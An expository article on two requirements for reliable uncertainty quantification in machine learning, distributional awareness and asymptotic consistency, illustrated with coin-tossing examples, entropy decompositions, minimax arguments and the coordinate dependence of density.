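# Two requirements for reliable uncertainty quantification: distributional awareness and asymptotic consistency

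## What do the two requirements say?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far people can trust a prediction. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood-test results, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Many methods also produce a number meant to show how uncertain the prediction is. When the number is high, people can refer the case to a human expert or treat it as a sign that the input resembles nothing in the training data. The number is useful for these purposes only if it behaves sensibly whether data are scarce or plentiful.

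*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) sets two requirements for reliable uncertainty quantification. The first, distributional awareness, is that "uncertainty is higher in low-density regions of the covariate space" (covariates are the features that describe an input), and higher still outside the training distribution. Roughly, a predictor's uncertainty should be higher where it had few examples to learn from. The second is asymptotic consistency: "Epistemic uncertainty vanishes asymptotically, while aleatoric uncertainty may persist." This means roughly that, as the training sample grows, uncertainty from ignorance should go to zero, while uncertainty from noise can remain.

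The three statisticians wrote down the two requirements because a popular method, evidential deep learning (EDL), fails to meet them. In EDL, a single network outputs a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities, and users treat the spread of that distribution as a measure of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Carlotti and colleagues proved that, under ideal training, a single constant chosen in advance by the developer determines the reported uncertainty at every training input, regardless of the number of training examples.

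### Terms and measures

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if we knew its true probabilities given the available features. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are. The amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on which features are available. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and area often differ in whether they sell in that time, and more sales records won't change that, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding location to the features removes much of it.

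Training examples come from a process called the training distribution, which produces some inputs often, some rarely and some never. Its density at an input measures how common such inputs are, and its support is the region of input space where it can produce data. Suppose a classifier learns from the chest X-rays of one hospital's adult patients. An X-ray of a hundred-year-old lies in a low-density part of the support, while a photograph of a cat lies outside the support. Another decade of X-rays from the hospital would include more hundred-year-olds but still no photographs of cats. Researchers call test inputs from the training distribution in-distribution, and inputs from anywhere else out-of-distribution (OOD).

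An ordinary classifier makes a first-order prediction, which is a single vector $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$ of probabilities for the $K$ classes that add up to one. This vector cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. For example, a 50% probability of heads may be based on a thousand tosses or on no data. A second-order distribution $Q$ is a probability distribution over the possible vectors $\theta$, and its spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

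The standard choice for $Q$ in classification is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class, $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, with sum $\beta_0$. The average probability of class $k$ is $\beta_k / \beta_0$, and the distribution tightens as $\beta_0$ grows. Its great convenience is that Bayesian updating reduces to counting. If the starting parameters are $\alpha_k$ and the data contain $c_k$ labels of class $k$, the updated parameters are $\alpha_k + c_k$. Researchers therefore call the amount that a method adds to a Dirichlet parameter a pseudo-count, and read it as a number of labels observed near the input, even when a neural network produced the amount and nobody counted anything. Vacuity, a common score of epistemic uncertainty in evidential learning, is

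$$u = \frac{K}{\beta_0}.$$

If every starting parameter equals 1, vacuity is 1 before any data and $K/(K+n)$ after $n$ labels.

Outside evidential learning the usual score comes from information theory. The entropy of a probability vector, $H(\theta) = -\sum_k \theta_k \log \theta_k$, is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all outcomes are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, examine a decomposition on which much of the field has settled:

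$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[H(\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual vectors. Fixing $\theta$ removes any doubt about the probabilities, so the entropy of each vector reflects only noise. The last term is the mutual information between the outcome $Y$ and the unknown vector $\Theta$, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the true probabilities.

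The same formula works for a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starts. Averages over the networks replace averages over $Q$, and mutual information measures how much the networks disagree. Heiss and colleagues compare the networks to doctors. If every doctor is too unsure to name a disease, the pooled opinion is vague and the mutual information is zero. If the doctors confidently name different diseases, the pooled opinion can be just as vague, but all of its entropy is mutual information.

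### Two coins

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, call coin flipping the prototype of aleatoric uncertainty, and a coin can illustrate both requirements. Suppose a coin is fair but nobody knows it. A uniform prior treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This is the two-class Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to 1, or Beta(1,1). With this prior, the posterior is Beta(6,6) after five heads in ten tosses and Beta(501,501) after 500 heads in 1,000.

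| Tosses (half heads) | Second-order distribution | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 1 |
| 10 | Beta(6,6) | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| 100 | Beta(51,51) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | Beta(501,501) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

The average prediction is one half in every row, so total entropy stays at $\log 2$, about 0.693 nats, and only its split between average entropy and mutual information changes. For Beta$(a,a)$ with whole-number $a$, the average entropy is $\frac{1}{a+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{2a}$. After ten tosses, this is $\frac17 + \frac18 + \dots + \frac1{12} \approx 0.653$, which leaves 0.040 for mutual information. Beyond the first few tosses, mutual information falls roughly as $1/(2n+4)$ for $n$ tosses, so doubling the data roughly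 halves the epistemic uncertainty.

Asymptotic consistency holds here because the epistemic part approaches zero and the aleatoric part approaches the true entropy of a fair coin. The word "may" in the requirement allows for other coins, such as a two-headed one. After 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses of that coin, the total entropy would be about 0.008, and both parts would go to zero with further tosses.

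Suppose there is a second coin that nobody has ever tossed. Carlotti and colleagues describe a simple Bayesian model that covers this case. The model gives each distinct input its own Dirichlet prior and counts labels separately for each input, so an input with no labels keeps its prior. The second coin therefore keeps the values in the top row of the table, a mutual information of 0.193 and a vacuity of 1, however often anyone tosses the first coin. This continued uncertainty about the second coin is distributional awareness, and it is compatible with the shrinking uncertainty about the first.

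The two coins also show a gap in the wording of Carlotti and colleagues' first requirement, which doesn't specify the kind of "uncertainty" it means. It needs to mean epistemic uncertainty, because the coin with 1,000 recorded tosses and the untossed coin have exactly the same total entropy, and only the epistemic part distinguishes them. The reason Carlotti and colleagues give for the requirement, limited information about the label probabilities, also describes epistemic uncertainty. The gap affects one of their measures, the Brier score, which is the squared distance between predicted probabilities and a target, where lower is better. For OOD inputs, they use the uniform distribution as the target. The predictions for both coins would score perfectly, even though one coin has been thoroughly studied, because the score depends only on the average prediction and not on the kind of uncertainty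 behind it.

Mutual information can be higher for someone who knows a good deal about a coin than for someone who knows nothing about it. A uniform prior over the coin's bias represents maximal ignorance, yet under the decomposition most of the uncertainty is aleatoric, at 0.500 nats (0.72 bits), and only 0.193 nats (0.28 bits) is epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when the coin is certainly either two-headed or two-tailed, with even odds, even though a single toss would then settle which it is. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses more than ignorance. It still ranks the two coins on the table correctly, but a method that relies on it could in principle score a partly understood input as more uncertain than a wholly unknown one, which is the reverse of distributional awareness.

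The model with separate counts also shares nothing between inputs. If the second coin came from the same mint as the first, the thousand tosses would be informative about it, and a sensible predictor would use them. The limit is more serious with continuous inputs such as images, because practically every new input differs from every training input and so counts as an untossed coin. As Carlotti and colleagues point out, the model then returns its prior everywhere, even in the middle of the training data. Any usable method needs a way to determine which inputs are near enough to share labels, and theirs uses an estimate of the input density. "Scarce" in distributional awareness therefore always depends on some notion of nearness, and two methods can differ on whether an input is unfamiliar even if both calculate correctly.

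### Meeting one requirement without the other

Neither requirement implies the other. For example, a device could store a list of coins with recorded tosses, and output an uncertainty of 0.2 for any coin on the list and 1 for any other, without ever giving a probability of heads. This device is distributionally aware in a crude way, because it distinguishes new coins from listed ones. It is not asymptotically consistent, because its uncertainty for a listed coin stays at 0.2 however many tosses are recorded, and it never gets closer to the true probability of heads.

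The opposite failure is far more common. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the name "probabilistic agent" for a learner that commits to a single hypothesis and outputs a single first-order prediction, as ordinary neural classifiers do. Such a learner always reports zero epistemic uncertainty. If its estimate converges to the true probabilities as data accumulate, it satisfies asymptotic consistency, because its epistemic uncertainty is zero in the limit and the entropy of its prediction converges to the true noise level. But it also reports zero epistemic uncertainty for the untossed coin, where it still outputs some probability of heads, perhaps one half.

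Carlotti and colleagues showed how separate the underlying skills are by removing components of their own method, one at a time. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with Japanese characters from K-MNIST as OOD inputs. They measured novelty detection by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance. Without the component that predicts the class, the system classified 9.8 per cent of the digits correctly, which is about chance, and had an AUROC of 0.9998. Without the component that estimates density, its accuracy was 99.6 per cent and its AUROC was 0.514. A benchmark that tested only one of the skills would therefore have given a nearly perfect score to a system that lacked the other.

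If the second requirement means only that reported epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data grows, the version without a class predictor meets it while still being unable to tell a 3 from an 8. Its Brier score on digits was 0.9, exactly what a predictor gets by giving all ten digits equal probability. Its pseudo-counts nevertheless grow with the size of the training sample, so its second-order distribution will tighten around ten equal probabilities and its reported epistemic uncertainty will go to zero. The requirement is therefore useful only on a stronger reading, in which the second-order distribution tightens around the true outcome probabilities. Carlotti and colleagues prove a theorem of this stronger kind for their full method. The word "consistency" also suggests the stronger reading, since statisticians call an estimator consistent when it converges to the right value.

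### Where the expectation comes from

The names of the two requirements date from February 2026, but Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) already contained both in substance. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away, except for out-of-distribution inputs, and its measurements from image tasks were consistent with this. It also argues that a system that models only aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that matter in safety-critical uses.

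The group around the computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier stated the idea more carefully. Shaker and Hüllermeier tied epistemic uncertainty to two quantities. It falls as the number of observations grows, and it rises with the size of the hypothesis space, the set of candidate models the learner chooses from, because a learner with weaker assumptions needs more data to settle on one. They wrote that a consistent learner finds the best hypothesis in its space in the limit of infinite data. That hypothesis may not be the truth, since the space may not contain it. Wimmer and colleagues then described how an ideal measure should behave. As the sample grows, epistemic uncertainty should fall from its maximum to zero, and total uncertainty should fall to the true aleatoric level. Epistemic uncertainty should jump when the input belongs to a class absent from the training data.

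More recent statements add conditions. Heiss and colleagues expect high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data only "in the absence of strong prior knowledge". If the true relationship is known to be linear, for instance, a model may be justifiably confident when extrapolating in some directions. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes both behaviours. Mutual information goes to zero if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values, but at an OOD input it "can remain large" because the training data do not constrain it there. "Can" is much weaker than distributional awareness requires. If an ensemble's members happen to agree about an OOD input such as a cat photograph, the ensemble violates the requirement but is still consistent with the paper's description.

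*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into four sources: variation between training runs, variation between possible datasets, bias from a model class that does not contain the truth, and doubt about whether an input falls within the domain where the training data are informative. Only the first two disappear with unlimited data and ideal training, so it is reasonable to require asymptotic consistency for them. Model bias remains however much data there is, and distributional awareness addresses doubt about the domain.

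By November 2026 the expectations had reached undergraduate teaching. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), the lecture notes for a course at the University of Groningen, lists them as criteria for judging a method. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for smaller training sets and higher outside the training set than inside it, and aleatoric uncertainty should not change with the size of the training set. Two of the listed criteria are stricter than anything in Carlotti and colleagues' version. The first is that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set, on the grounds that the model has learned everything there. This is too strong as a general rule. A coin with ten recorded tosses is inside the training set, but its mutual information of 0.040 nats is still eighty times the figure after a thousand tosses. The second is that aleatoric uncertainty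 is never exactly zero, because every dataset contains some noisy or mistaken labels. This is a fair description of real datasets, though a two-headed coin with accurate records would be an exception.

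## Why should uncertainty rise away from the training data?

A warning that an input is unfamiliar lets people withhold a prediction, call in an expert or collect more labels. A classifier can be accurate on familiar inputs without giving this warning.

Bacteria are a good example, because biologists keep discovering new ones. In real samples, 60 to 80 per cent of the genetic sequences can come from classes that nobody has studied. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, trained a network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their genetic sequences, then tested it on those classes and sixty others discovered later. The network identified 84.4 per cent of the familiar sequences correctly, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones was only 0.640. A deep ensemble raised the accuracy to 87.2 per cent and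 the AUROC to just 0.671.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains why ordinary networks are poor at raising their uncertainty away from the training data. Their confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, where the leading classes are equally probable, rather than its distance from the training data. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs by weight, using cats of 3 to 5 kg and dogs of 20 to 30 kg, and puts the boundary at 12 kg. A 500 kg horse is far on the dog side, so the classifier labels it a dog with near certainty.

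In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues still recommend distance from the boundary for finding ambiguous cases when all test inputs come from the training distribution. They recommend distance from the training data when the distribution is likely to shift and the worst case matters.

### A game against nature

The formal argument in the two papers uses a game between a model and an opponent called nature. The input space has two parts, the domain that produced the training data and everything outside it. Inside the domain, the model has learned the label probabilities, and nature can't change them. Outside it, no amount of in-domain data determines the label probabilities, so nature can choose any. The model commits to a prediction, and nature then picks the label distribution that maximizes the loss. The model aims to minimize this worst-case loss, and a prediction that does so is called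 minimax.

Take the Brier score as the loss. If the model predicts probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and nature puts all its probability on class $j$, the loss is

$$(1-p_j)^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} p_k^2 \;=\; 1 - 2p_j + \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

The loss is largest when the true class is the one to which the model gave the smallest probability. If the prediction is uniform, the loss is $1 - 1/K$ whichever class is true. Any other prediction has a smallest probability below $1/K$ and a sum of squared probabilities above $1/K$, so its worst-case loss is larger. With two classes, a prediction of 0.95 can lead to a loss of 1.805, while a prediction of 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction is also the unique minimax prediction for a broad family of other losses, including the logarithmic score.

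The full solution combines the two parts of the input space. If $w$ is the probability that the input is in-domain and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction that the model learned from its data, the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) \;=\; w\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, the in-domain prediction gives the first a probability of 0.95, and the probability that the input is in-domain is 0.6. The combined probability of the first class is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.199 nats to 0.539, and it would reach the maximum of 0.693 if the input were certainly outside the domain.

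The proof assigns every input to one of two disjoint parts of the input space, so strictly it covers only weights of 0 and 1. A direct calculation covers inputs whose membership is uncertain. In the example, nature controls only the remaining 0.4 of the probability, so the true probability of the first class lies between 0.57 and 0.97. The midpoint, 0.77, minimises the largest possible squared distance from the true probability. If the Brier score instead compares the prediction with the actual label, the minimax answer is 0.57, because label noise then also raises the expected score. Under both scoring methods, the prediction moves towards even odds as the input becomes less likely to be in-domain.

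### The definition of distance awareness

Since the solution contains $w$, Liu and colleagues argue that a good predictor must be able to estimate it, and that this requires a sense of how far an input lies from the training data. They call a predictor distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictive distribution, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big),$$

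where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the training domain, $v$ is a monotonic function and $d$ is an average distance from $x$ to the inputs in that domain. The 2020 paper averages squared distances and the 2022 paper averages plain ones. Their model example is a Gaussian process, a method that treats function values at nearby inputs as strongly correlated and at distant inputs as nearly independent. With a suitable kernel (the function that sets the correlation), its variance climbs back to its starting value of 1 as the input moves away from the data. SNGP, the network that they designed from this argument, has an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

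Averaging the distances is a problem when the data have a gap in the middle. Suppose half the training inputs are at −10 on a line and half at +10. The mean squared distance is 200 from either cluster but only 100 from the empty point at 0, so the 2020 definition treats the empty point as closer to the data than the training points are. With plain distances, the average is 10 everywhere from one cluster to the other, so the definition doesn't distinguish the gap from the clusters. A Gaussian process with a short correlation length correctly has high variance at 0, and so fails the definition it is meant to illustrate. Distance to the nearest training points fits the intended meaning better.

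The definition also follows from the game less strictly than the phrase "necessary condition" in both papers implies. An in-domain input with a true 50% chance of each label has an entropy of 0.693 nats, more than the 0.539 of the doubtful input above, so the minimax predictor's entropy doesn't always increase with distance from the training data. The game does show that the predictor needs $w$, or something that plays the same role.

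### Distance, density and learned features

"Away from the training data" can mean far from every training point, in a region of low input density, or in a region of low density in a network's learned feature space. These definitions often give different results. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 patients, 990 with ages spread evenly from 20 to 80 and ten with ages from 91 to 100, one at each age. A new patient aged 95 is at distance zero from a training point, but the density at that age is about a sixteenth of the density at 50. Density is the better guide here because there is only one label at 95 to learn from.

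Density alone is not enough either, because epistemic uncertainty depends on the number of nearby labels, which is roughly the sample size times the density. With a million patients in the same proportions, the density at age 95 would not change, but there would be a thousand labels at that age. The method of Carlotti and colleagues therefore multiplies its estimate of the input density by the sample size.

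The requirement also calls for more uncertainty about rare patients inside the domain. The game doesn't justify this, because in the game the model has the true label probabilities everywhere in the domain. The justification is that rare patients provide fewer labels, and a second-order distribution based on one label is wider than one based on a thousand.

Learned features are the numbers in a network's later layers. Measuring density there avoids comparing images pixel by pixel, which often has little to do with what they depict. Posterior Network, an evidential method that Carlotti and colleagues compare with their own, estimates density from these features. However, a network trained only to separate its classes may discard the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar input and place it among familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

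### Density depends on the coordinates

Density also has a defect that more data cannot fix. It measures probability per unit of input space, so it changes when somebody records the same inputs in different units or on a different scale. Suppose the journeys in a dataset have speeds $v$ between 10 and 100 km/h, with density proportional to $1/v$. One analyst records speed, another hours per kilometre, and a third the logarithm of speed.

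| Recorded quantity | Density at 10 km/h | Density at 100 km/h | Rarer journey, judged by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, $v$ | 0.043 | 0.0043 | The fast one |
| Hours per kilometre, $1/v$ | 4.3 | 43 | The slow one |
| Natural logarithm of $v$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | Neither |

The journeys are identical in all three rows, and each analyst can convert one record into another without losing information. The table follows from the change-of-variables formula, which for an invertible re-encoding $z = f(x)$ of a single number is $p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f'(x)|$. Re-encoding therefore lowers the density where it stretches the scale and raises it where it compresses the scale.

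Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, a suitable re-encoding can give every input almost any density, including the same density for all. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. One of their examples is an image of mostly near-black pixels, with a few white ones that look like obvious anomalies. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than the black ones, but they occupy a region of colour space a thousand times smaller. Their density is therefore the same, and a perfect density model would flag only a particular shade of dark grey.

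Even changing the units of the inputs changes the pseudo-counts. Suppose the inputs are lengths, the sample size is 1,000 and the density at some length is 0.5 per metre. The pseudo-count is sample size times density, or 500. In centimetres the density is 0.005 and the pseudo-count is 5. With two classes and starting parameters of 1, vacuity is 0.004 in metres and 0.29 in centimetres, although the ranking of inputs stays the same. The discrepancy arises because the expected number of neighbours is sample size times density times neighbourhood size, and Carlotti and colleagues' approximation leaves out the last factor.

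Le Lan and Dinh discuss one remedy, which is to divide the density by a second, "background" density that describes where anomalies are likely to be. Re-encoding the data changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing where the anomalies will be. Using the density alone is the special case where the background is uniform in whatever coordinates the data came in.

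Whether an input is inside the support doesn't depend on the coordinates in this way, which favours the simple division of the input space in Liu and colleagues' game. But that division is fragile. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to a set of images makes the density positive everywhere in pixel space, so nothing is outside the support. Measuring distance also requires choosing a metric. Liu and colleagues ask for a "suitable" one, such as similarity of meaning for sentences, because inserting the word "not" can reverse what a sentence says. Distributional awareness therefore relies on a judgement about which differences between inputs matter, and that judgement can't be made from the training inputs alone.

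### When extrapolation is justified

A uniform prediction is right only if the labels outside the domain have no connection to those inside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this is conservative. It suits a cancer model that might be applied to a different cancer needing a completely different treatment. It is less suitable when an image classifier trained to recognize trucks is shown a pickup truck, because "truck" is a better guess than the other classes.

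Heiss and colleagues give a clearer counterexample. Their training data cover electronic components only from 10 °C to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. An input of 500 °C is far from the training data, but a component at that temperature would almost certainly fail. The minimax prediction would be a 50% chance of failure, which no engineer would accept. They add that direction matters as well as distance. If one label becomes steadily more common along some direction in the data, an input far out in that direction deserves moderate epistemic uncertainty, because trends often but not always continue. An equally distant input in a direction where the data show no such trend deserves more uncertainty.

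Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, show that extrapolation is impossible without an assumption about the function outside the support of the data, and that this assumption determines how uncertainty behaves there. Linearity is one such assumption. If the function is known to repeat with a given period, enough data from one full period determine it everywhere, so a prediction a thousand periods away is no more uncertain than one nearby. A physical law can also constrain the function far from any measurement.

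Under a weaker assumption, uncertainty does rise away from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann suppose that the function is nowhere steeper or flatter than it is within the observed range. This restricts the values the function can take outside that range without fully determining them. Say a quantity rises by between 1 and 2 units per degree throughout the observed temperatures, and stands at 150 at the highest of them, 100 °C. At 110 °C it must then lie between 160 and 170, and at 150 °C between 200 and 250, so the interval widens from 10 units to 50.

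*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* shows the same dependence in learned models. In a one-dimensional regression test, several methods had similar accuracy and uncertainty bands inside the training interval, but their bands differed outside it, where they were determined by each method's built-in assumptions. Rising uncertainty is therefore a sensible default when little is known beyond the training data, but it is a mistake when a well-tested law implies that uncertainty should not rise.

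### Total or epistemic uncertainty?

The game supports a rise in total uncertainty, because the model can choose only a single vector of probabilities, which expresses only total uncertainty. The example of the two coins suggests that the requirement should be about epistemic uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) states the requirement that way, and its estimates of epistemic uncertainty rose outside the training data's support in a one-dimensional test.

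In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) pointed to a tension between the two versions. He considered an ensemble whose members get better at giving the uniform answer on OOD inputs. If every member gives exactly that answer, the mutual information is zero, as with the doctors who are all too unsure to name a disease. An ensemble that plays the game perfectly would therefore have no measured epistemic uncertainty on OOD inputs, where it should have the most.

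The range of values the true probability could take expresses ignorance better than the uniform prediction does. In the worked example, the true probability could lie anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97, a range of 0.4. If the in-domain prediction had been 0.5 instead of 0.95, the range would have run from 0.3 to 0.7, which is also 0.4 wide. The width is always $1 - w$, whatever the in-domain prediction, so it grows with doubt about the domain even when the prediction stays at 0.5 and its entropy is already at its maximum. This width measures epistemic uncertainty, which a single prediction can't show.

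TabPFN, a widely used model, sometimes satisfies only one of the two versions in practice. It is a transformer for tabular data that reads a training set and predicts labels for new rows without further training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) estimates TabPFN's epistemic uncertainty from how much the predicted probability changes as training examples are added one at a time. On a simple logistic-regression task, epistemic uncertainty was highest for OOD inputs. On two toy datasets with classes in interlocking curves, TabPFN's predictions far from the data were close to uniform, so total uncertainty was high, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimation method suggests why, since a prediction that stays close to uniform whichever examples are added will produce a low estimate.

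Which kind of uncertainty people need depends on how they will use it. Heiss and colleagues regard total uncertainty as the relevant quantity for deciding whether to act on a prediction, since noise and ignorance are both reasons for doubt. They recommend epistemic uncertainty for deciding which labels to collect. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, notes that researchers who design experiments already use mutual information in this way, under the name "expected information gain". Fortini and colleagues describe a problem with using total uncertainty in Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for the best design by using the results of earlier experiments to choose each new one. Existing versions built on TabPFN choose experiments by total variance, so they run too many in regions where the results are merely noisy.

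## When does epistemic uncertainty vanish with data?

A hospital can improve automatic diagnoses by paying for more labelled scans if the classifier has too little training data, or for sharper scanners if the existing images are ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty can guide this choice only if it falls as labels accumulate. A score that is 0.2 after both ten labels and ten thousand can't be used to predict how much another thousand would help.

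A flat loss curve doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty has vanished. As Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, the model may have learned everything there is to learn, or it may have stopped improving some way from the truth.

### Two formal conditions

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) turned the requirement into two conditions. A learner sees $N$ independent labels drawn with fixed true probabilities $\theta^*$, like repeated tosses of one coin, and outputs a second-order distribution $Q^{(N)}$. Let $U$ measure the spread of that distribution, for example by its entropy.

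Condition A1 is that expected uncertainty never rises with another label, and that it falls between at least two sample sizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(Q^{(N+1)})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(Q^{(N)})\big] \quad \text{for every } N.$$

Condition A2 is that the second-order distribution converges to a point mass on the true probabilities:

$$Q^{(N)} \xrightarrow{\;P\;} \delta_{\theta^*} \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

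Each condition excludes a failure that the other allows. A learner that always puts all its belief on the observed frequency of heads meets A2, because that frequency converges to the true probability. But like the probabilistic agent described earlier, it reports no epistemic uncertainty at any sample size, which breaks A1. Bengs and colleagues proved that some common losses for evidential networks produce this behaviour. A learner whose belief concentrates steadily around 0.7, regardless of the tosses, becomes less uncertain as A1 requires, but it breaks A2 because it converges to the wrong answer for almost every coin.

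A1 concerns expected uncertainty because a surprising label can rightly make a learner less sure. After ten heads in ten coin tosses, a uniform prior gives a Beta(11,1) posterior with standard deviation 0.077. If the next toss is a tail, the posterior becomes Beta(11,2) and the standard deviation rises to 0.096.

Even in expectation, A1 is slightly too strict. Suppose a learner has a Beta(11,1) prior, which strongly favors heads, but the coin is fair. The variance starts at 0.0059. A head would lower it to 0.0051 and a tail would raise it to 0.0093, so the expected variance after one toss is 0.0072. The entropy of the second-order distribution also rises on average. This learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but still violates A1 because its prior is confident and wrong. A fairer condition would apply only once the data outweigh the prior.

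The conditions also do not specify how much uncertainty a learner should report at any given sample size. As Bengs and colleagues stress, epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare with the reported one, since it depends on the learner's prior knowledge and assumptions.

### How fast Bayesian uncertainty shrinks

Statisticians call a Bayesian method consistent if its posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. For a coin with a uniform prior, this takes only a short calculation. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the posterior has

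$$\text{mean } m = \frac{h+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}.$$

The numerator of the variance is at most ¼, so the variance goes to zero however the tosses land. The mean converges to the true probability by the law of large numbers. Together, these facts imply A2.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how fast the posterior narrows and what shape it takes in regular models with a fixed number of parameters. Roughly, a model is regular if its predictions vary smoothly with its parameters, different parameter values give different predictions, and the true value isn't at the edge of the allowed range. With enough data, the posterior is close to a bell curve centred on the best estimate, and the prior no longer matters. For a coin with probability of heads $\theta$, the variance of the curve after $n$ flips is about $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. The theorem also implies that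 a 95 per cent Bayesian interval contains the true parameter value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. So in this setting researchers can check whether the reported epistemic uncertainty is about the right size, even though it has no true value.

The decay of mutual information follows from the variance. Mutual information depends on how much $\theta$ varies and how sharply the entropy curve bends. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

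$$I(Y;\Theta) \;\approx\; \frac12 \cdot \underbrace{\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}}_{\text{bend of the entropy curve}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}_{\text{posterior variance}} \;=\; \frac{1}{2n}.$$

The terms in $\theta$ cancel, so epistemic uncertainty about a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time falls at the same rate as for a fair coin. The formula matches the earlier table for the fair coin at 100 and 1,000 tosses. After ten tosses it gives 0.05, above the exact 0.040, because the approximation is less accurate with so few tosses. The theorem doesn't cover a two-headed coin, whose true probability of heads is 1, at the edge of the range, but a direct calculation gives about $0.42/n$, which is nearly the same.

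Other uncertainty scores for the same posterior shrink at different rates. Between ten and 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, mutual information falls by a factor of eighty, but the standard deviation falls only by a factor of nine, from 0.139 to 0.016, because it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, work out the case of Bayesian linear regression. The variance of a prediction is the noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the parameters, and the second term never rises when data arrive, whatever the new labels are. For a large number $N$ of examples, the epistemic part of the entropy at input $x$ is about

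$$\frac{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}{2N},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which have mean zero. Averaged over inputs like those in training, this equals the number of parameters divided by $2N$. With five parameters and 1,000 examples, it is 0.0025 nats. An input ten times as far from the centre has a hundred times as much epistemic uncertainty and needs a hundred times as much data to reach the same level. It does get there, because a linear relationship that holds everywhere connects distant inputs to nearby ones.

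### What the guarantee assumes

The convergence theorem in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* also covers methods without a Bayesian posterior. It treats a model as a collection of hypotheses, such as the networks in an ensemble, with a random index that picks one. Suppose some ideal setting of the parameters makes every hypothesis give the true outcome distribution at a given input. If training converges to that setting as data accumulate, the mutual information at that input goes to zero.

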